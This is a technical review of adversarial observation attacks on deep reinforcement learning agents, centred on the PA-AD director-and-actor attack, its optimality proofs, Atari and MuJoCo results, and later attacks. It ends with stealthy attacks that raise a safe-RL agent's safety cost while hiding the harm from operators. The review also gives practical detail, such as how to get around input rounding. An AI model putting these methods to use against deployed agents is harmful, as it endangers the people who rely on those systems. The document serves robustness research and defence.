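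[ 2γC / (1 − γ)² ] · √(β / 2)

where β is the largest KL divergence between the attacked victim and the deceptive policy in any state, and C measures how much a deviation from the deceptive policy can matter in a single step. With γ = 0.99 and C = 1, keeping this term below 50 requires β to be below about 0.00001. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the victim copies the deceptive policy almost perfectly everywhere.

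On Atari, an attacker can sometimes make the victim take any action it chooses. Sun and colleagues picked target actions at random for a Pong DQN and used 100 gradient steps to trigger them. With a perturbation budget of 0.005, they succeeded every time, compared with 15% of the time for an image classifier of similar design. If the attacker can trigger any action in every state, making the victim imitate the worst policy is optimal. However, Sun and colleagues' main Pong comparison used a budget 25 times smaller, which may put some actions out of reach. The attacker then has to learn which changes in behaviour it can cause, as PA-AD does by training on the victim's responses.

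## Choosing a change of behaviour instead of a change of pixels

A false observation does harm only through the victim's response, so an attacker that alters thousands of pixel values in Pong is in effect choosing among six joystick actions. Sun and colleagues therefore describe an attack by the behaviour it produces. In their method, PA-AD, a learned network called the director chooses how the victim's behaviour should change. The actor, which is not learned, searches for an observation that causes that change. In theory, a perfect director with a perfect actor does as much damage as the optimal adversary.

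### The policies an attacker can reach

A fixed victim under a fixed adversary behaves like an agent that sees the true state but follows a different policy. If the car steers right with probability 0.1 at its true position and 0.8 at the false one, reporting the false position amounts to replacing 0.1 with 0.8. The damage a replacement policy does depends only on the environment, whereas the damage an observation does also depends on the victim's network. Sun and colleagues add that tampering with the victim's actions also replaces its policy, so the same theory covers attacks on both observations and actions.

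The budget limits which replacements are possible. In a single state, the attacker can produce the action distributions

K(s) = { π(· | o) : o in B(s) }

The attacker forms a reachable policy by choosing one member of K(s) for each state, independently of the choices in other states. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) uses this independence to derive a separate gradient for the perturbation in each state.

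In the two-decision example, the attacker could move the probability of a1 by at most 0.2 in S1 and 0.5 in S2. K(S1) therefore contains every probability from 0.6 to 1.0 and K(S2) every probability from 0.4 to 1.0, so the reachable policies form a rectangle.

If π is continuous, as it is for a neural network that outputs probabilities, the set of reachable policies is connected (in one piece) and compact (bounded and including its edge). B(s) is a solid box that includes its surface, so it has both properties, and a continuous function preserves them. Combining the sets for finitely many states preserves them too. Because the set of reachable policies is compact, there is a farthest policy that the attacker can reach in any given direction.

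This argument assumes that the adversary can show any point in the box, including points that are not true states. If it can only report neighbouring cells of a grid, K(s) is a few separate points, which is compact but not connected.

A larger budget can only add members to K(s), so the optimal attack never gets weaker as the budget grows. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) proves the corresponding result for agents whose sensors have uncertain error rates. It then finds the largest tolerable error by repeatedly narrowing an interval instead of testing every size.

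### Changing the policy in one state

The main result about PA-AD uses a lemma from *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (Dadashi, Taïga and colleagues, 2019). If two policies differ in only one state, moving gradually from one to the other by mixing their action probabilities there changes the values of all states monotonically and in the same direction, or not at all.

Dadashi and colleagues prove this with matrix algebra, but following the agent from one visit to s to the next gives the same result. For each action a in s, let G(a) be the expected discounted reward from taking a until the agent next returns to s. Let H(a) be the expected discount factor at that return, or 0 if the agent never comes back. If p(a) is the probability of a in s, then

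V(s) = Σₐ p(a) G(a) / [ 1 − Σₐ p(a) H(a) ]

G and H do not depend on p, because they describe what happens between visits to s. As the policy moves along the line, the numerator and denominator of this fraction each change at a constant rate, and the denominator stays positive because H(a) is at most γ. The fraction therefore only rises, only falls or stays constant. The value of any other state is the reward collected before reaching s plus a discounted share of V(s), so it moves in the same direction as V(s).

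An agent's value usually does not change in proportion to its behaviour. In an example from Dadashi and colleagues, one action ends the episode with a reward of 1, while the other leaves the agent where it is with no reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent that always picks the rewarding action has a value of 1. An agent that picks it half the time still has a value of 0.91, because it can try again at the next step.

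The lemma fails if the policy changes in several states at once. Suppose the victim in the two-decision example takes a1 with the same probability in both states, and that probability rises from 0 to 1. The victim's value starts at 6, falls to 5.1 when the probability is 0.3, and then climbs to 10.

### Why some optimal attack goes to the edge

Call a member of K(s) outermost if no other member lies farther from the victim's true behaviour π(· | s) in the same direction. The boundary theorem of Sun and colleagues states that some optimal attack uses an outermost distribution in every state. The proof improves any optimal attack until it has this property:

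1. Take an optimal reachable policy π*. Zhang and colleagues had already shown that an optimal adversary exists for a fixed victim.
2. If π* is not outermost in some state s, let p′ be the farthest member of K(s) in the same direction. The distribution π*(· | s) then lies on the line between π(· | s) and p′.
3. Compare three policies that all follow π* outside s. In s, the first uses the victim's true behaviour π(· | s), the second uses π*(· | s), and the third uses p′. All three are reachable, the first because B(s) contains the true state.
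4. By the lemma, values change in only one direction from the first policy to the third. They cannot rise from the first to the second, because the second is optimal for the attacker. They therefore cannot rise from the second to the third.
5. The third policy is at least as damaging as an optimal one, so it is optimal too. Replace π* with it and repeat the argument in the next state.

(The published proof compares π* with the victim's whole policy, although the lemma applies only to policies that agree outside s.)

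The theorem also needs a small correction, because its published definition excludes leaving the victim's behaviour unchanged. If the victim already takes the worst available action in some state, the attacker should report the truth there. The theorem holds if "no change" counts as an option.

With two actions, there are only two directions in each state: more a1 or less a1. In the two-decision example, the attacker therefore needs to consider only the four corners of the rectangle:

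| Probability of a1 in S1 | Probability of a1 in S2 | Victim's value in S1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 4.0 |

The theorem does not show which corner is best. MinBest and MinQ also go to a corner, but to the one worth 4.8. The director has to learn the right direction in each state, which requires planning.

Observations have no comparable property. A GPS reading 40 centimetres off may make the car steer into the wall, while one a metre off makes it brake. The most harmful observation can lie anywhere in B(s), because a network's response can go up and down along a line of observations.

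### A picture with two states

Sun and colleagues illustrate the theory with a process from the paper by Dadashi and colleagues. It has two states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.8:

| State | Action | Reward | Chance that s1 comes next | Victim's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | a1 | −0.1 | 0.90 | 0.215 |
| s1 | a2 | −1.0 | 0.20 | 0.429 |
| s1 | a3 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.356 |
| s2 | a1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.271 |
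| s2 | a2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.592 |
| s2 | a3 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.137 |

Because there are only two states, each policy can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its values in s1 and s2. The victim's policy is at (1.56, 3.49). The best policy takes a3 in s1 and a2 in s2, and is at (3.13, 5.31). The worst takes a2 in s1 and a3 in s2, and is at (−1.74, −0.72).

Dadashi and colleagues proved that the values of all possible policies fill a polytope, a shape with flat sides that may have dents. For two states, this is a region with straight edges. Sun and colleagues trained a DQN on the two-state process, encoding the states as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let an adversary change each number by up to 0.8. The values under 100,000 random perturbations filled a smaller region inside the first, and the attacker seeks its lower left corner.

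They also tested a simpler attack that could change the victim's behaviour only in s1, to any distribution within a straight-line distance of 0.2, so K(s1) is a disc. Since only one state changes, all the resulting values lie on a line from (1.38, 3.41) to (1.74, 3.57). MinBest, MaxWorst and MaxDiff all went to the edge of the disc but missed the lowest value, which PA-AD found.

The table shows why two of these attacks fail. The victim's most probable action in s1 is a2, although a3 is better. MinBest reduces the probability of a2, which raises the victim's value in s1 from 1.56 to 1.59. MaxWorst increases the probability of a1, the action with the lowest value under the victim's policy, which lowers the value to 1.41. MinQ, which was not in the comparison, would come within about 0.001 of the optimum. The example therefore illustrates the geometry well but gives little evidence about the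 benefit of planning.

Sun and colleagues also state that the reachable values always form a polytope. This is true if each K(s) is a convex shape with finitely many corners, because each corner can then be treated as an action in the theorem of Dadashi and colleagues. It is not true in general. If K(s) is a disc in both states, for example, the most harmful point on the disc in s1 moves gradually around the edge as the value of s2 changes, so the region of reachable values has curved sides. *The Geometry of Robust Value Functions* (2022) describes a similar effect in robust MDPs, where some surfaces that are flat in an ordinary MDP become conical. PA-AD does not depend on the polytope claim, because the boundary theorem requires only the lemma about single states.

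### The director's decision process

Sun and colleagues formulate the director's task as a Policy Adversary MDP, which has the same states and discount factor as the victim's process. The director's action is a direction u, a list with one number between −1 and 1 for each of the victim's actions. The numbers must sum to zero, because any probability that some actions gain must come from the others. With three actions, u = (1, −1, 0) means moving probability from the second action to the first. Multiplying u by a positive number has no effect.

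The actor, written g(u, s), turns this request into an observation. It solves

maximise ‖π(· | o) − π(· | s)‖ over o in B(s)

subject to [π(· | o) − π(· | s)] · u = ‖π(· | o) − π(· | s)‖ · ‖u‖

The dot product of two vectors equals the product of their lengths only if they point the same way. The constraint therefore makes the victim's behaviour change exactly in direction u, and the objective makes the change as large as the budget permits. The result is an outermost distribution unless no perturbation within the budget can change the behaviour in that direction.

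The actor is part of the transition rule and the reward:

P̂(s′ | s, u) = Σₐ π(a | g(u, s)) P(s′ | s, a)

R̂(s, u) = −Σₐ π(a | g(u, s)) R(s, a)

SA-RL treats the victim and the environment as a single unknown process. For the director, that process also includes the actor. The director proposes a direction, then receives the next state and the negated reward, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train it. Only the actor needs access to the victim's network.

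### When a direction is out of reach

Sometimes no permitted observation shifts the victim's behaviour in the requested direction. The true state still satisfies the constraint, because it causes no change in behaviour and so makes both sides of the equation zero. The actor therefore passes the true state to the victim, which acts normally for that step.

The director can therefore request no change when that is the best option. Suppose reporting the truth in s is strictly better for the attacker than any alternative, and some direction u is reachable. The opposite direction −u cannot also be reachable, because by the lemma one of the two would lower the victim's value. Requesting −u therefore produces no change.

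However, the constraint could make learning almost impossible if taken literally. If the observation is a single number and the victim has four actions, K(s) is a curve in a three-dimensional space of distributions. A direction chosen at random will almost certainly miss this curve, so the victim would behave normally every time and a director exploring at random would learn nothing. In practice, the actor accepts an observation whose effect is only roughly in the requested direction.

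### Naming an action

The process is simpler for a deterministic victim, such as a DQN. K(s) is then a list of the actions that the attacker can trigger in s, and the director simply names a target action t. The actor looks for the observation that gives t the largest lead over its closest rival:

maximise π(t | o) − max over a ≠ t of π(a | o), over o in B(s)

If the lead is positive, the victim takes action t. If it is negative for every permitted observation, the actor cannot make the victim take t. The victim then takes whichever action ranks highest under the observation the actor found, which may be its usual action or a third one. The director does not need advance information about which actions it can trigger, because it learns from the consequences of each request.

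This solves the problem with the two-stage attack of Qiaoben and colleagues, whose target policy may be unreachable. In the fork-in-the-road example, the director finds that the car arrives safely and collects a reward of 10 when sent left, but ends up in the mud with a reward of −10 when sent right. The director therefore learns to send the car right.

For continuous actions, the director outputs a target, such as a list of joint torques, and the actor finds the observation that brings the victim's action closest to that target. If the victim adds random noise to its actions, the actor uses the victim's average action instead.

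*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) splits the attack in a similar way for teams of agents. At each step, a learned policy selects one agent and a harmful action for it, and a separate procedure then searches for an observation that makes the agent take that action.

### Why an optimal director is an optimal adversary

The optimality theorem for PA-AD states that the best policy in the director's process always produces an optimal observation attack, for any victim and any budget. For a victim with random actions, the argument goes as follows:

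1. By the boundary theorem, there is an optimal attack π* that, in every state, either leaves the victim's behaviour unchanged or uses an outermost distribution.
2. A director can reproduce this attack. Wherever π* changes the behaviour, it requests the direction π*(· | s) − π(· | s). The entries of this difference sum to zero and lie between −1 and 1, so the request is valid.
3. There is only one outermost distribution in any given direction, so the actor's observation makes the victim behave exactly as π* prescribes. Several observations may have this effect, but it doesn't matter which one the actor chooses.
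4. Wherever π* leaves the behaviour unchanged, the director can request a direction that is out of reach. If every direction is reachable, the lemma implies that some outermost distribution is equally damaging, and the director can request that one.
5. Some director therefore does as much damage as the optimal adversary. No director can do more, because the actor only ever shows permitted observations. The best director must then match the optimal adversary in every state.

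The proof for a deterministic victim does not need the boundary theorem. If some permitted observation would make the victim take an action, the director can trigger that action by naming it. The director can therefore choose any response that an observation attack could produce.

The director's process and SA-RL's therefore have the same best possible result, but they differ in how hard it is to find.

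### The size of the learning problem

The networks need very different numbers of outputs:

| Task | SA-RL | Director |
|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 28,224 | at most 18 |
| Ant | 111 | 8 |
| Walker2d and HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 |

When the victim is a deterministic Atari agent, the director chooses from the same joystick actions as the victim, so learning to attack is much like learning to play. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* still describes the smaller search space as PA-AD's main feature.

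The difference in the number of outputs is much smaller on Hopper than on Atari, and it can favour SA-RL. For example, SA-RL would need fewer outputs to attack a controller that reads three sensors and chooses from 200 settings. PA-AD also makes exploration easier, because its actor skips small changes in behaviour and goes straight to the limit of what the budget permits. Sun and colleagues give this as the reason PA-AD came close to the lowest possible return on MountainCar, where SA-RL had stalled.

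The director still has to interpret the whole image to decide what the victim should do, so its input is no smaller than SA-RL's. The actor still has to find all 28,224 values, but it can follow the victim's gradient instead of learning them by trial and error.

### What the proofs assume

The proofs cover processes with finitely many states, and the Policy Adversary MDP also assumes finitely many victim actions. Sun and colleagues extend the algorithm, but not the proofs, to the continuous actions of the MuJoCo tasks.

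They also assume that the actor always finds the best permitted observation. For a neural network, this optimisation problem has many local optima, so a gradient method may miss an observation that would trigger the requested action. The director cannot compensate by learning longer. SA-RL does not have this limitation, because its network can in principle learn to output any permitted observation.

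Finally, the director has to find the best policy in its own process, which deep reinforcement learning does not guarantee. Sun and colleagues argue that poor exploration of a large process weakens an attack more than an imperfect actor does. This claim can't be checked against the theory, which assumes that neither problem exists.

The method is still valid when the actor is imperfect. As long as the actor follows a fixed rule, the director's problem is an ordinary MDP, and the director can learn the best attack that this actor can carry out.

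## The director and the actor at work

The optimality proof for PA-AD assumes an actor that always finds the best permitted observation. The program that Sun and colleagues published in 2021 uses an actor that takes a single gradient step, which needs much less computation. The proof doesn't cover this actor, so only experiments can show how strong the resulting attack is.

### One time step

Suppose the car is driving beside the wall again, and the director is partway through its training. One time step runs as follows:

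1. The director, a neural network, reads the true state s and samples a request. For a victim that picks its actions at random, the request is a direction u in which to shift the action probabilities. For a DQN, it is a target action t.
2. The actor computes how well the victim's response matches the request, and how each number in the observation affects that match.
3. It moves every number by the full budget ε in the direction that improves the match: o = s + ε · sign(gradient).
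4. The victim receives o and acts. The environment pays r and moves to s′.
5. The program stores s, the request, −r and s′, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the director.

The program stores the director's request rather than the change in behaviour that followed. If the request is a right turn and the actor only makes the car drive straight, the director still learns the value of that request in that state. After training, each step of the attack requires one pass through the director's network and one gradient computation through the victim's.

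### Balancing distance and direction

In theory, the actor must shift the victim's action probabilities exactly in direction u. A neural network rarely allows this, so Sun and colleagues replace the strict condition with a bonus. For a victim with random actions, the actor maximises

J(o) = ‖π(· | o) − π(· | s)‖ + λ · cos( π(· | o) − π(· | s), u )

The first term is the distance between the victim's new behaviour and its normal behaviour. The second is the cosine similarity between the actual change and the requested one, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The constant λ, which is 1 by default, weights the second term.

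Suppose the car normally steers left with probability 0.7, goes straight with probability 0.2 and steers right with probability 0.1. The director requests u = (−1, 0, 1), which means moving probability from left to right. The actor compares three permitted observations:

| Observation | Left, straight, right | Distance | Cosine | J with λ = 1 | J with λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 5.07 |
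| B | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.87 | 1.11 | 4.58 |
| C | 0.20, 0.80, 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 1.15 | 2.58 |

The exact actor would choose A, the only observation that shifts the behaviour precisely as requested. With λ = 1, the approximate actor chooses C, which makes the car go straight and rules out the right turn. With λ = 5, it chooses A, although A hardly changes anything. The director can partly make up for such errors by learning which requests lead to a crash, regardless of their intended meaning.

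The objective also has no usable gradient at the true state, because the change in behaviour there is zero and has no direction, which leaves the cosine undefined. The actor must therefore compute its gradient at a slightly disturbed observation, much as MaxDiff does.

### Target actions and target torques

For a DQN victim, the actor maximises the difference between the target action's probability and the highest probability among the other actions, with probabilities computed from the action values. It can also minimise the cross-entropy loss, −log π(t | o), which is common in targeted attacks on image classifiers.

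The two objectives can rank observations differently. Suppose one observation gives the target action a probability of 0.40 and its rivals 0.50 and 0.10, while another gives the target 0.38 and its rivals 0.31 each. The first scores better on cross-entropy because 0.40 is higher than 0.38, but it leads the victim to take a rival action. The second scores better on the original objective because the target's lead over its strongest rival is +0.07, compared with −0.10 for the first, and it leads the victim to take the target action.

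With continuous actions, the actor minimises ‖π(o) − t‖, the distance between the victim's average action and the target. This objective has a gradient at the true state unless the victim is already producing t. But a signed step always uses the whole budget, so it can overshoot a target close to the victim's normal action.

Sun and colleagues also describe a version that controls how random the victim's actions are. It minimises the KL divergence between the victim's action distribution and a normal distribution centred on the target action t, with a chosen spread. A small spread pushes the victim to take the target action more reliably. They did not need this version in their MuJoCo experiments because the victims always took their mean action.

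### What an untrained director can already do

An untrained SA-RL adversary adds random noise to the observation. An untrained PA-AD director requests random changes in the victim's behaviour, but the actor still makes each requested change as large as its gradient step allows. At the start of training, PA-AD therefore behaves much like MaxDiff. On Ant, the victim's return under MaxDiff was a third of its return under random noise, which suggests how much stronger PA-AD can be than SA-RL at this stage.

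Sun and colleagues plotted the training of both attacks on Ant and on the pole-balancing task, averaging ten runs of each. On Ant, PA-AD reduced the victim's return substantially from the beginning. On the pole-balancing task, both attacks ended up equally strong, but PA-AD reached that strength sooner.

The paper attributes this head start to the actor always maximising the distance from the victim's normal behaviour. This fits the objective for victims with random actions, but the objective for continuous actions contains no such term. On Ant, the head start more likely comes from the targets, since random torques are usually far from the ones that keep the robot running.

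### Results on Atari games

Sun and colleagues also ran PA-AD in the 13 Atari tests in which SA-RL had barely done better than random noise. They trained both attacks with ACKTR, a relative of A2C, for the same number of frames. The table compares PA-AD with the most damaging one-step attack in each of nine tests:

| Game and victim | Budget ε | Budget in grey levels | Natural return | Strongest one-step attack | PA-AD |
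|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 21 | −14 | −21 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 0.0005 | 0.13 | 46,278 | 5,765 | 0 |
| Boxing, DQN | 0.001 | 0.26 | 96 | 52 | 19 |
| Alien, DQN | 0.00075 | 0.19 | 1,623 | 775 | 256 |
| Freeway, DQN | 0.0003 | 0.08 | 34 | 12 | 9 |
| Seaquest, DQN | 0.0005 | 0.13 | 10,650 | 2,337 | 2,304 |
| Pong, A2C | 0.0005 | 0.13 | 20 | −11 | −13 |
| RoadRunner, A2C | 0.002 | 0.51 | 34,367 | 5,410 | 2,773 |
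| Seaquest, A2C | 0.005 | 1.28 | 1,752 | 46 | 4 |

PA-AD had the lowest average in all 13 tests. Against the DQN in Pong, it made the victim lose every point, and in RoadRunner it left the victim with a score of zero. The one-step column shows the best one-step attack for each test, so an attacker who had to choose one in advance would usually do worse than those results. MinQ came closest to PA-AD against the DQN in RoadRunner, MaxDiff came closest against the A2C victim in Seaquest, and a version of MinBest with momentum came closest in most other tests. All the one-step attacks except plain MinBest took ten gradient steps per observation, while PA-AD took one.

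Some of the leads are small. Against the DQN in Seaquest, the difference is 33 points, but single episodes varied by more than 800 points under either attack. Over 1,000 episodes per attack, the standard error of the difference is about 38 points, so this is effectively a tie. PA-AD's two-point lead over momentum MinBest against the A2C victim in Pong is too large to come from random variation between episodes, but it could still come from luck in training the director.

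Sun and colleagues suggest that changes this small can redirect a DQN partly because of how it learned. Training teaches an image classifier to rate the correct label far above the others, but it teaches a DQN only to estimate values accurately. In many moments of a game, several actions are almost equally good, so a tiny disturbance can change which one ranks highest. The researchers add that the usual DQN has only five layers, while advanced image classifiers can have a hundred.

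### Less than one grey level

Twelve of the 13 budgets are smaller than one grey level (1/255), so the attacker again needs access to the unrounded numbers that enter the network.

The victim's software could erase the attack in 11 of the 13 tests by rounding each input to the nearest grey level. The exceptions are the A2C victims in Seaquest and RoadRunner. In RoadRunner, the budget is just over half a grey level.

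The BankHeist test used budgets large enough for the pixel changes to survive rounding. PA-AD left the A2C victim with a return of 436 at a budget of one grey level and 284 at three, compared with 972 and 697 for MinBest. PA-AD's advantage therefore doesn't depend on fractions of a grey level, although the test covered only one victim in one game.

### Results on simulated robots

On the MuJoCo tasks, Sun and colleagues attacked the same PPO victims that Zhang and colleagues had attacked with SA-RL. They trained 50 directors with different settings and reported the most damaging one. They compared it against the published SA-RL returns, which came from a larger search.

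In December 2025, *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* reported new tests of both attacks on newly trained ordinary agents, again with the same budgets:

| Task | 2021: natural return | 2021: SA-RL | 2021: PA-AD | 2025: natural return | 2025: SA-RL | 2025: PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 636 | 160 | 3,081 | 79 | 823 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 1,086 | 804 | 4,662 | 719 | 336 |
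| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | −660 | −356 | 5,048 | −213 | −69 |
| Ant | 5,687 | −872 | −2,580 | 5,381 | −1,398 | −3,107 |

PA-AD was clearly stronger on Ant, where it led by about 1,700 points in both comparisons. Ant has by far the longest observation of the four tasks, so a smaller search should help most there. PA-AD also did more damage on Walker2d in both comparisons.

On HalfCheetah, SA-RL was the stronger attack both times. In theory, both attacks have the same best possible result, so either the director had not found its best policy or the actor's gradient steps missed harmful observations that SA-RL learned to produce directly.

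On Hopper, the ranking of PA-AD and SA-RL reversed between 2021 and 2025. PA-AD reduced the victim's return to 160 in 2021, well below SA-RL's 636, but in 2025 it left the victim with 823, while SA-RL left it with only 79. Even the one-step attack Robust Sarsa, at 756, did slightly more damage than PA-AD to the 2025 victim. A tester who ran only PA-AD would have overestimated that victim's return under attack about tenfold. When observations are short, it makes sense to run both PA-AD and SA-RL and keep the lower return.

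### Computing time and settings

Sun and colleagues timed both attacks on a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. Training ran for 5 million steps on Ant and 2 million on the other tasks.

| Task | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 1.92 hours | 1.46 hours |
| HalfCheetah | 1.76 hours | 1.40 hours |
| Ant | 4.88 hours | 3.76 hours |

PA-AD took 20% to 24% less time to train than SA-RL. Its director is smaller than SA-RL's adversary, which saves more time than the extra gradient through the victim adds. An actor that took many gradient steps per observation could cancel this saving. On Ant, the more important gain was a much stronger attack from the same number of training steps. Training 50 directors one after another on Ant would still take almost eight days at this speed.

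The attack also seems insensitive to λ, the weight on direction. Sun and colleagues tried seven values between 0.2 and 5:

| Victim | Natural return | Lowest return under attack | Highest return under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −20 | −18 |
| Boxing | 96 | 14 | 21 |
| Ant | 5,687 | −2,597 | −2,239 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 795 | 954 |

These differences are small compared with the variation between episodes, but the test is hard to interpret. The constant λ appears only in the objective for victims with random actions. The main MuJoCo experiments used the objective for deterministic victims, which has no λ, yet their returns on Ant and Walker2d are identical to those for λ = 1. The paper does not explain how λ entered the attack on these two victims.

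PA-AD also has ordinary reinforcement learning settings, such as the learning rate. In a comparison of 216 combinations of these settings on Walker2d, far more produced a strong attack with PA-AD than with SA-RL.

### Where the method breaks down

The actor needs the victim's gradients. For this reason, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, classifies PA-AD as a white-box attack, even though a learner chooses the direction. Sun and colleagues suggest that an outsider could compute the attack on a substitute agent, but they did not test this, and the optimality guarantee would no longer apply. They argue that PA-AD is more useful to defenders than to attackers, because developers have access to their own agents' gradients.

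The actor can fail even with white-box access. If the victim's software rounds every input before it reaches the network, a tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the output, so the gradient is exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the actor returns the true state whatever the director outputs. A very small gradient would not cause this problem, because the signed step ignores the gradient's size.

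An agent can therefore appear robust to PA-AD only because the actor failed. SA-RL learns only from rewards, so it could still attack such an agent if the budget were large enough for its perturbations to survive the rounding. A tester who knows about the rounding can also leave it out when computing the gradient, then feed the resulting observation to the complete system.

PA-AD's smaller search matters less when the victim has about as many actions as the observation has numbers. Sun and colleagues expect PA-AD to need slightly more computation than SA-RL in that case, because its actor also has to compute a gradient. If there are far more actions than numbers in the observation, they recommend SA-RL.

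The experiments provide little evidence about cases where the observation has fewer numbers than there are actions. The pole-balancing task has four numbers and two actions, although Sun and colleagues describe it as such a case. MountainCar is one, with two numbers and three actions, and PA-AD still did better there, lowering the agent's return to −199.45, compared with −128 for SA-RL.

### Attacks published since 2024

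In February 2024, *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* still described PA-AD as "the currently strongest attack" and used it as the hardest test for a new defence. It treated SA-RL as weaker, but the 2025 results on Hopper and HalfCheetah show that this ranking does not hold for every victim.

Several later papers report stronger attacks, but their tests don't show whether these attacks would beat a well-trained PA-AD adversary. Zhang, Duan and colleagues, for example, compared STAR only with one-step attacks, which do not plan ahead. On the Aliengo robot, STAR lowered the forward speed from 3.78 to 3.27 metres per second, while the best one-step attacks lowered it to 3.40.

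*CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) provided a direct comparison using attacks on DreamerV3, an agent that plays from camera images and keeps a memory of past images in a learned model of its environment. This memory makes the agent harder to attack, because changing one image may have little effect if the next image contradicts it.

CIVA first collects 600 harmful perturbations, each of which lowers the victim's estimate of its future reward. It then finds the 32 patterns that best account for them. During the attack, it searches only for mixtures of these patterns instead of adjusting all 12,288 numbers in the image separately. It also blends each new mixture with the previous one so the perturbation changes slowly.

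Every attack in the comparison could change each pixel by up to 24 grey levels:

| Attack | Walker task | Pong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 952 | 21 |
| MaxDiff | 935 | 7 |
| One fixed pattern for all images | 731 | 18 |
| PA-AD | 787 | 17 |
| CIVA | 704 | 3 |

This walker task is camera-based and comes from a different collection, so its returns are not comparable with those for Walker2d. Each result averages only five episodes.

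CIVA lowers the victim's estimate of its future return, as the old critic attack does. It does not plan ahead, and the victim's bad actions are a side effect. Its advantage seems to come from the choice of patterns. The victim's return on the walker task rose to 887 when Wang and colleagues replaced the 32 patterns with random ones, and it was 832 when they searched all pixel values without patterns or blending. Turning off only the blending lowered the return slightly, to 697, so blending made the attack less noticeable but no stronger.

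The PA-AD result is hard to accept as a fair test of the original method. In Pong, PA-AD had about 470 times the budget that Sun and colleagues used to make a DQN lose every point, yet the victim still scored 17. PA-AD also did much less damage than MaxDiff, although even an untrained director should be close to MaxDiff. DreamerV3's memory could explain part of this, since the original director receives only the true state, not the victim's memory.

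The comparison's set-up may explain more. Its rules let attackers prepare with unattacked episodes and optimise signals from the victim's network, whereas a director has to learn from rewards under attack. The appendix also describes PA-AD as a policy that outputs the perturbation itself, with no separate director and actor, which is closer to SA-RL. The experiment therefore shows that CIVA is effective against an agent with memory, but not that it is stronger than PA-AD.

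Some recent defences use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, to reconstruct the true observation before the victim acts. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* reports that these defences also withstand PA-AD, even with large budgets, because small changes to separate pixels rarely alter what the image depicts. Its attack, SHIFT, has no per-pixel budget and generates realistic images of a different situation, such as a crossing without its pedestrians. SHIFT reduced the returns of defended agents by more than half in various environments. It did so without a learned plan, by generating images that steer the victim towards actions with a low value under its normal policy, which is essentially the MinQ score.

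## Changing the attacker's goal and the limits on its perturbations

Most of the attacks so far had the same goal, the lowest possible return, and the same limit, a fixed budget at every time step. The theory does not depend on either. A new goal changes the reward in the attacker's decision process, and a new limit can change its state:

| What changes | Attacker's reward | Attacker's state | Is some optimal attack deterministic and memoryless? |
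|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | the victim's reward, negated | s | yes |
| The goal is to cause safety violations | the victim's safety cost | s | yes |
| The goal is a behaviour that people prefer | a score learned from comparisons | s | yes |
| The goal is to cause violations without lowering the average return | the safety cost, with a constraint on the return | s | not always |
| Each perturbation must stay close to the last one | any | s and the last perturbation | yes, given the larger state |
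| One total budget covers the whole episode | any | s and the remaining budget | yes, given the larger state |

McMahan and colleagues showed that the basic reduction still holds when only the reward changes. The boundary theorem behind PA-AD also still holds, because its lemma about changing a policy in one state is true for every reward function.

### Safety costs instead of lost reward

In safe reinforcement learning, the agent receives a cost as well as a reward at each step. The cost is zero unless the agent does something unsafe, such as hitting a wall or breaking a speed limit. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest return among those whose expected total cost stays below a limit κ. For such an agent, a low return is a poor measure of harm, because a car that never moves has a low return but is safe.

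Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, therefore judge an attack by how much it raises the total cost. They call it stealthy if it doesn't lower the return, since a sharp fall in return could alert the operator. They propose two attacks:

Maximum cost: max over o in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | o) Q_c(s, a)

Maximum reward: max over o in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | o) Q_r(s, a)

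Q_c and Q_r are the victim's expected future cost and reward. Both attacks are versions of MinQ with a different value to optimise. Liu and colleagues prove that a deterministic attack is optimal for each goal over a whole episode, but the attacks they tested look only one step ahead, using values calculated as if there were no further interference.

### Why a higher return can be unsafe

Suppose a car can drive slowly, for a return of 60 and no cost, or fast, for a return of 100 and a cost of 40. Its average cost must not exceed 10. The best it can do is drive fast in a quarter of its episodes, which gives an average return of 70 and an average cost of 10.

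The best safe return is 70, so any policy with a higher average return must break the limit. Liu and colleagues call such policies "tempting". An attack that raises the return of an optimal victim makes its behaviour tempting in this sense, and therefore unsafe. An operator who watches only the return would see an improvement. As the example also shows, the best safe policy uses up its whole cost allowance, so any additional cost takes it over the limit.

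The argument requires an optimal victim, but trained agents often aren't optimal. An overcautious agent can gain return under attack without becoming unsafe. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, one specially trained agent's return rose from 506 without an attack to 553 under the maximum-cost attack, while its average cost stayed at 0.0.

### What the two attacks did

The victims were agents trained with PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that adjusts a penalty on cost during training. In the Run tasks, a robot earns reward for speed but incurs a cost for crossing a boundary or exceeding a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond the safe region. The budget was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots. Each cell gives the return, then the cost:

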